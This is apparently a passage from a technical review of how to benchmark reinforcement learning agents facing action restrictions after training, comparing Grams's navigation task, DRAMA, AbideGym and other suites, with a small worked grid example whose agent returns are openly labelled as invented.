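The restrictions should arise naturally from the task, as obstacles do in navigation. Grams argues that artificial restrictions would need careful justification and that the results might not carry over to other problems. These concerns matter less for restrictions that appear after training, because many real ones, such as a burnt-out motor, have nothing to do with the task. Artificial restrictions are also easier to control, because a designer can block one move in one place, whereas an obstacle blocks a range of headings that changes with the agent's position.

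A benchmark should give an advantage to agents that handle the restrictions well. If one allowed action is as good as another, the differences between agents are due to chance. Random replacement is a simple check because it ignores the policy whenever the policy chooses a forbidden action. PPO with random replacement still reached the goal in 94 percent of attempts with a single obstacle, so that test barely rewarded good handling of the restrictions. Grams suggests adding fixed obstacles that the agent knows from training. Passing a new obstacle on the wrong side could then lead to a long detour around a familiar one.

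Grams also requires dynamic restrictions, because an agent can learn restrictions that depend only on what it observes, which makes the problem ordinary reinforcement learning. That reasoning applies to agents that train with restrictions. An agent that trained without them has had no chance to learn them, so even a fixed restriction is a fair test. Requiring restrictions to change during the test would exclude cases such as permanent motor failure.

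Finally, the designer must be able to adjust the number of restrictions and the share of actions left. Grams's task allows both, but the tests changed them together. For the methods that enforce restrictions, going from one obstacle to 14 reduced the average share of available headings from 82–88 percent to 65–69 percent. It also raised the average number of separate intervals from at most 1.14 to between 1.3 and 1.5, and required agents to get past more obstacles in a row. Any of these changes could have caused the lower success rates.

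According to *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026), a common flaw is that making a standard task harder often changes several of its properties at once. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining randomly generated tasks with settings that researchers can control directly. In the navigation task, a designer could block the same share of headings in every test but split the blocked headings into one, two or four separate ranges.

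### What the metrics measure

Four of Grams's seven metrics measure performance. The average return and the share of attempts that reach the goal show how well a trained agent does, and the number of steps to the goal indicates how direct its route was. The fourth metric, the number of training steps an agent needs before it solves more than 80 percent of its attempts, measures how fast it learns.

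The share of headings allowed, the length of each allowed interval and the number of intervals are control variables used to check that the restrictions occurred and that adding obstacles made them more severe. Without this check, an agent whose usual route misses the obstacle would seem to cope perfectly. Grams therefore left several runs out of the single-obstacle test.

A designer could avoid removing runs by recording each trained agent's route as it completes the task without restrictions, then blocking a move on that route. Different agents would face different restrictions, so it would be fairer to compare their shortfalls than their returns.

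The control variables also depend on the agent's route, so their values can differ between agents on the same map. Calculating them along the best allowed route would give each variable a single value per map.

### The best return still possible

None of the seven metrics measures the best performance achievable under the restriction. Grams acknowledges a related gap and recommends that future experiments control for how far the optimal restricted policy deviates from the learned one.

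On a small grid, a program can calculate the restricted optimum exactly by working backwards from the goal. For the navigation task, a planner that knows where the obstacles are could search a few hundred possible headings at each step. Agents without a map may be unable to match the planner's return, but the best return of any tested agent gives a lower limit on the optimum. If the two returns are close, the designer knows the restricted optimum well enough.

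The thesis already contains such a lower limit. TD3 with continuous masking averaged 113.88 on the crowded maps after training among obstacles. The masked Q-network, which coped best of the agents trained without obstacles, averaged 108.31 on the same maps, so its shortfall was at least 5.57 points.

#### Proof that each test is solvable

Grams's program keeps obstacles at least 0.4 units apart to avoid dead ends. If that is the distance from edge to edge, the narrowest gaps are too small for the agent, which is a disc 0.8 units wide. The maps were solvable anyway. Multi-pass scaled TD3, trained among obstacles, failed in only two of its 240 attempts on the crowded maps. Six policies attempted each map, so at least four solved every map.

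It would be safer to prove before the test that each map can be solved, because a map on which every agent fails could be either impossible or very hard. The proof also has to account for the agent's limits, such as its maximum turn and the 40 steps it has to reach the goal.

#### Severity as distance from learned behaviour

Grams's agents had more trouble on detours far from their usual route, so a designer could measure a restriction's severity by counting how many states on the best route it allows were rarely visited in training. A restriction that blocks half of all headings would then count as mild if the best detour stays within states the agent visited often.

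Pleiss and colleagues measure a similar distance, though they change the agent's state, not its actions. In training, every number that describes the state lies between 0 and 1. The tests use states further and further outside that range. When the range was up to 20 percent wider, the agents' actions were on average 1.4 percent worse than within the training range, and when it was 80 to 100 percent wider, they were 5.1 percent worse. If agents did best within the training range, their performance tended to drop more outside it.

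#### Momentary and persistent versions

A benchmark should apply the same restriction for one step in some tests and for the rest of the attempt in others. This would check the prediction that masking accurate action values is guaranteed to be optimal only when the restriction lasts one step. Grams's obstacles don't separate the two cases, because they stay in place during a test but block different headings as the agent moves.

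Grams also proposes a task in which the agent causes its own restrictions. Choosing an action earns a reward but makes similar actions unavailable for a while, as might happen when extracting oil from neighbouring sites. A second task like this would help show whether results from navigation tasks apply elsewhere.

### A full experimental design

The basic experiment needs two groups of agents, one trained with restrictions and one without, and tests of both groups with and without restrictions. The tests with restrictions measure the shortfall and the training benefit. The tests without restrictions check that the group trained without them learned the task. They can also reveal a hidden drawback of training with restrictions, such as the quadrotor's reliance on its safety filter.

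**Training budgets.** Both groups need the same number of training steps, which Grams's groups did not have, and the same effort in choosing settings. Grams chose most settings by the return agents earned in training. That suits this question, because choosing them by how well agents handle the test restrictions would give the unrestricted group indirect experience of those restrictions.

A third group of agents could show how much of the benefit of training with restrictions comes from being forced into unfamiliar places. These agents would train without restrictions but start each attempt from a random position. If they coped as well as the group trained with restrictions, the wider experience would explain the benefit.

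**Held-out kinds of restriction.** Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games, is a common test of whether agents can handle new situations. As Kirk and colleagues describe it, agents train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels drawn from the game's full range. The equivalent for restrictions would be to train with some doors closed and test with others closed, which measures whether the agent can handle new examples of a familiar restriction. To test for an unforeseen kind, the designer has to leave a whole kind out of training, for example by training with closed doors and testing with a faulty motor.

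**Information.** Every method should receive the same information about the restrictions, whereas Grams's methods received different information. The designer could test each method with and without the allowed actions as an input. An agent that trains without restrictions would need to become familiar with these inputs, so the designer could vary them during its training without enforcing the restrictions they describe. However, the agent would then learn to ignore them.

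**Training runs.** The number of training runs matters more than the number of test attempts, because attempts by the same policy tend to share its weaknesses. Suppose the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With n runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of

10 × √(2/n)

The standard error is 5.8 points with six runs, the number Grams used, and 3.2 with twenty. With six runs, a real difference of 10 points is less than two standard errors and could easily look like chance. With twenty, it is more than three standard errors.

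Comparing many methods also produces false positives. Twelve methods form 66 pairs. Even if all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at a significance level of 0.05 would produce about three apparent differences on each metric, unless the designer corrects for the number of comparisons.

**Success and compliance.** If agents can break a restriction, the benchmark should report how often they reach the goal, how often they comply and how often they do both. The first two rates aren't enough on their own, because an agent may reach the goal by ignoring the rules or obey the rules by never moving. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 90 of 100 attempts but breaks the rule in 60 of those 90, while another reaches it in 50 of 100 and never breaks the rule. The first has the higher success rate, but it succeeds within the rules only 30 times, compared with 50 for the second.

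If software enforces the restrictions, every agent complies. A designer can still record how often the policy proposes a forbidden action, or how much probability it gives to forbidden actions before masking. This shows whether the policy itself has adapted or the software keeps correcting it.

### An example on a small grid

The following grid is small enough that a reader can calculate every optimum by hand. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall, and | is a door in the corridor between the start and the goal.

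```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
S  .  . |.  G
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

At each step, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or wait. If it arrives in fewer than 20 steps, it earns 20 minus the number of steps it took. Otherwise it earns 0. The corridor takes 4 steps, for a return of 16, and going round by the top or bottom takes 8.

The tests use three restrictions:

- **Pause:** the agent can't move right at its third step. It should wait once, for a total of 5 steps.
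- **Closed door:** the agent can't pass the door at any time. It should go round, in 8 steps.
- **Weak motor:** moving right works only at every other step, beginning with the first. The agent should use the corridor and wait between moves, for a total of 7 steps.

Two groups of masked Q-networks train for the same length of time. One group trains without restrictions, while the other trains with pauses and closed doors but never with a weak motor. Both receive a list of blocked moves at the start of each attempt, but during the unrestricted group's training these lists are made up and have no effect. The best possible returns in the table are exact, but the agents' average returns are invented.

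| Test | Best possible return | Trained without restrictions | Trained with restrictions | Shortfall, trained without | Training benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 16 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Pause | 15 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Closed door | 12 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | +10.0 |
| Weak motor (held out) | 13 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 |

The pause and the closed door can block the same move in the same cell, and the unrestricted group responds to both by waiting. Its learned values are based on the agent being able to move right at the next step. This is true for the pause, but at the closed door the agent usually waits until time runs out.

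The group trained with restrictions learned to go round a closed door. It often takes the same detour with a weak motor, although the detour takes at least 11 steps and the corridor only 7. Its average return over the three restrictions is 11.2, compared with 9.4 for the other group. That average alone would not show that training with restrictions made agents worse at two of the three tests.

Without the restricted optimum, both drops could be mistaken for moderate failures. The unrestricted group loses 3.3 points to the weak motor, but even a perfect agent would lose 3. The other group loses 4.0 points to the closed door, the same as a perfect agent would.

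The share of blocked actions is again a poor measure of severity. The weak motor blocks 10 percent of the agent's options (one of five moves at half of all steps), and the closed door blocks about 1 percent (one move in one of the 19 open cells). But the best route with a weak motor stays in the familiar corridor, while the route around the closed door is outside it for all seven cells between start and goal.

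A program that generates restrictions at random might combine the closed door with a broken "down" move. Both routes need that move, the bottom one at the beginning and the top one at the end, so the agent could not reach the goal. A planner would detect this, and the designer could discard the test.

If agents don't know in advance whether the door is closed, the designer must decide how often it is closed before calculating the restricted optimum. An agent that enters the corridor and has to turn back needs 12 steps in total, so trying the corridor first is better only if the door is closed in fewer than half of the attempts.

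### Adding restrictions with DRAMA

The DRAMA software can add such restrictions without changes to the environment's code. It works with environments from PettingZoo, a library for reinforcement learning with several agents. Before each agent's turn, a wrapper (a layer of software around the environment) gets a set of allowed actions from the restrictor. The wrapper passes this set to the agent along with the agent's observation, then carries out the action the agent returns if it is allowed.

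The restrictor can follow fixed rules or learn. According to DRAMA's source code, the restrictor observes the environment's full state by default and receives the sum of the agents' rewards. A learning restrictor would therefore look for restrictions that help the agents. A benchmark designer could reverse this reward to search for difficult restrictions. The designer would then have to exclude restrictions that make the task impossible, or the restrictor could succeed by blocking every action.

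DRAMA's *Restrictions* page lists the formats a restriction can take. For discrete actions, a restriction is either a set of allowed actions or a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. For a single continuous action, such as a heading, it can be a collection of intervals or a row of equally wide bins. The interval format includes functions that find the nearest allowed action or draw one at random, so it supports both projection and random replacement. More complicated restrictions can use a predicate, a function that returns "true" for every allowed action. But the software can't convert a predicate into a fixed-length list of numbers, so an ordinary network can't take it as input.

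For the grid, a designer would write a restrictor that removes "right" whenever the agent stands in front of the closed door. The pause and the weak motor need a restrictor that tracks the step number. DRAMA has no separate setting for how long a restriction lasts, because the restrictor sets a new restriction before every turn. Its *Mapless Navigation* example adapts Grams's task and uses a TD3 agent.

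DRAMA does not calculate the restricted optimum, check that a test is solvable, organise the training groups or score compliance. By default, a violation raises an error. To count violations and let the attempt continue, a designer must supply a function that records each violation and carries out whatever action replaces the forbidden one.

The violation check in the published code skips the discrete action numbered 0, because the check begins with "if action" and Python treats 0 as false. If "right" were action 0 on the grid, an agent that ignored the restriction could walk through the closed door and the code would not raise an error. A designer should test for this before relying on the software to enforce restrictions.

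### What existing suites test

Kirk and colleagues' 2021 survey catalogues 52 environments for testing how well agents generalise. Of these, 39 vary the states, 27 the observations, 19 the way states follow one another and 19 the rewards. The catalogue has no category for changes in the available actions. For example, a Procgen game may present unfamiliar levels, but the agent keeps the same controls.

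#### Environments with a known optimal policy

The environments of Pleiss and colleagues come closest to supplying the missing optimum. States and actions are lists of numbers. Before training begins, the software generates a random neural network that serves as the optimal policy, and the reward depends on how closely the agent's action matches that network's output:

similarity = 1 − (average difference between the two actions' numbers)

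reward = max(0, 4 × (similarity − 0.75))

The agent earns 1 for a perfect match and nothing for a similarity of 0.75 or less, since 0.75 is the average it could reach by always choosing the middle of the range. Because the optimal action is known in every state, the loss at every step is also known. Pleiss and colleagues tested PPO, TD3 and SAC with ten training runs for each setting.

These environments don't restrict actions, and adding restrictions to them would test projection poorly. An agent that follows the optimal policy earns 1 at every step, whichever state it is in, so all states are equally valuable at a given time. If a restriction blocks the optimal action for one step, the best substitute is therefore the closest allowed action. Projection picks that same action if it uses the same measure of distance, so it would be optimal by design. We would learn little from the test about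 tasks where the nearest action can lead the wrong way round an obstacle.

If the restriction persisted, the states would no longer be equally valuable. The agent should steer towards those where the optimal action is still available, but the known policy doesn't account for this, so the designer would have to calculate a new optimum.

#### Changes during an attempt

*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) changes the rules while the agent is acting. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. If it stays in one place for too long, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears, which unlocks the door when the agent steps on it. If the agent remains inactive even longer, the grid grows, for example from 4 by 4 cells to 6 by 6, and the agent returns to the start.

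This is a persistent change that makes a learned plan useless, but it isn't a pure restriction, because the agent loses one way of opening the door and gains another that didn't exist in training. The agent also triggers the change by standing still, so an efficient agent might never experience it, and agents that get stuck at different times would face different tests.

Aryan and colleagues say that the tile doesn't overlap with other objects, but they don't say that it is always on the agent's side of the locked door. A tile on the far side would make the task impossible.

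All of these problems could be fixed by making the tile work from the beginning of training, making the key fail at a set step or as soon as the agent picks it up, and using a planner to check that the agent can reach the tile. Aryan and colleagues suggest training an agent fully on the ordinary task before moving it to the changing one. This would provide half of the design described earlier, but they report no results from trained agents.

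#### Robust and action-constrained learning

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is much broader, with over 60 tasks in areas such as robotics and multi-agent systems. It can disturb the agent's observations, its actions, its rewards and how the environment responds. But disturbing an action is different from removing it. If noise turns a heading of 30 degrees into 33, the agent can still aim in any direction, and its best response may be to keep aiming at 30, whereas if 30 degrees is forbidden, it has to choose another heading.

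*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) does limit the actions themselves. It compares algorithms on several robot tasks with different types of constraint, and reports that a simple baseline was surprisingly effective. But every action must satisfy the constraints during training, so the benchmark measures how well agents learn under restrictions they will also face later. A designer could use the same tasks to test restrictions that appear only after training by adding a group of agents that learns without the constraints.

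The table shows how each suite compares with the requirements. "Possible" means a designer could build the feature with the software, and a dash means the requirement doesn't apply because the suite removes no actions after training.

| Requirement | Grams | DRAMA | Pleiss and colleagues | AbideGym | *Robust Gymnasium* | Kasaura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes actions after training | Yes | Possible | No | Partly, but adds a new solution | No, disturbs them | No, limits them during training |
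| Supplies the restricted optimum | No | No | No, only the unrestricted one | No | – | – |
| Ensures that tests are solvable | Not in advance | No | – | Not shown | – | – |
| Measures distance from learned behaviour | No | No | For states only | No | – | – |
| Compares momentary and persistent restrictions | No | Possible | – | No, persistent only | – | – |
| Tests both training groups with and without restrictions | Yes, but with unequal budgets | Possible | – | No | – | – |
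| Holds out a kind of restriction | No | Possible | – | No | – | – |
| Scores success and compliance separately | No | Possible | – | No | – | – |
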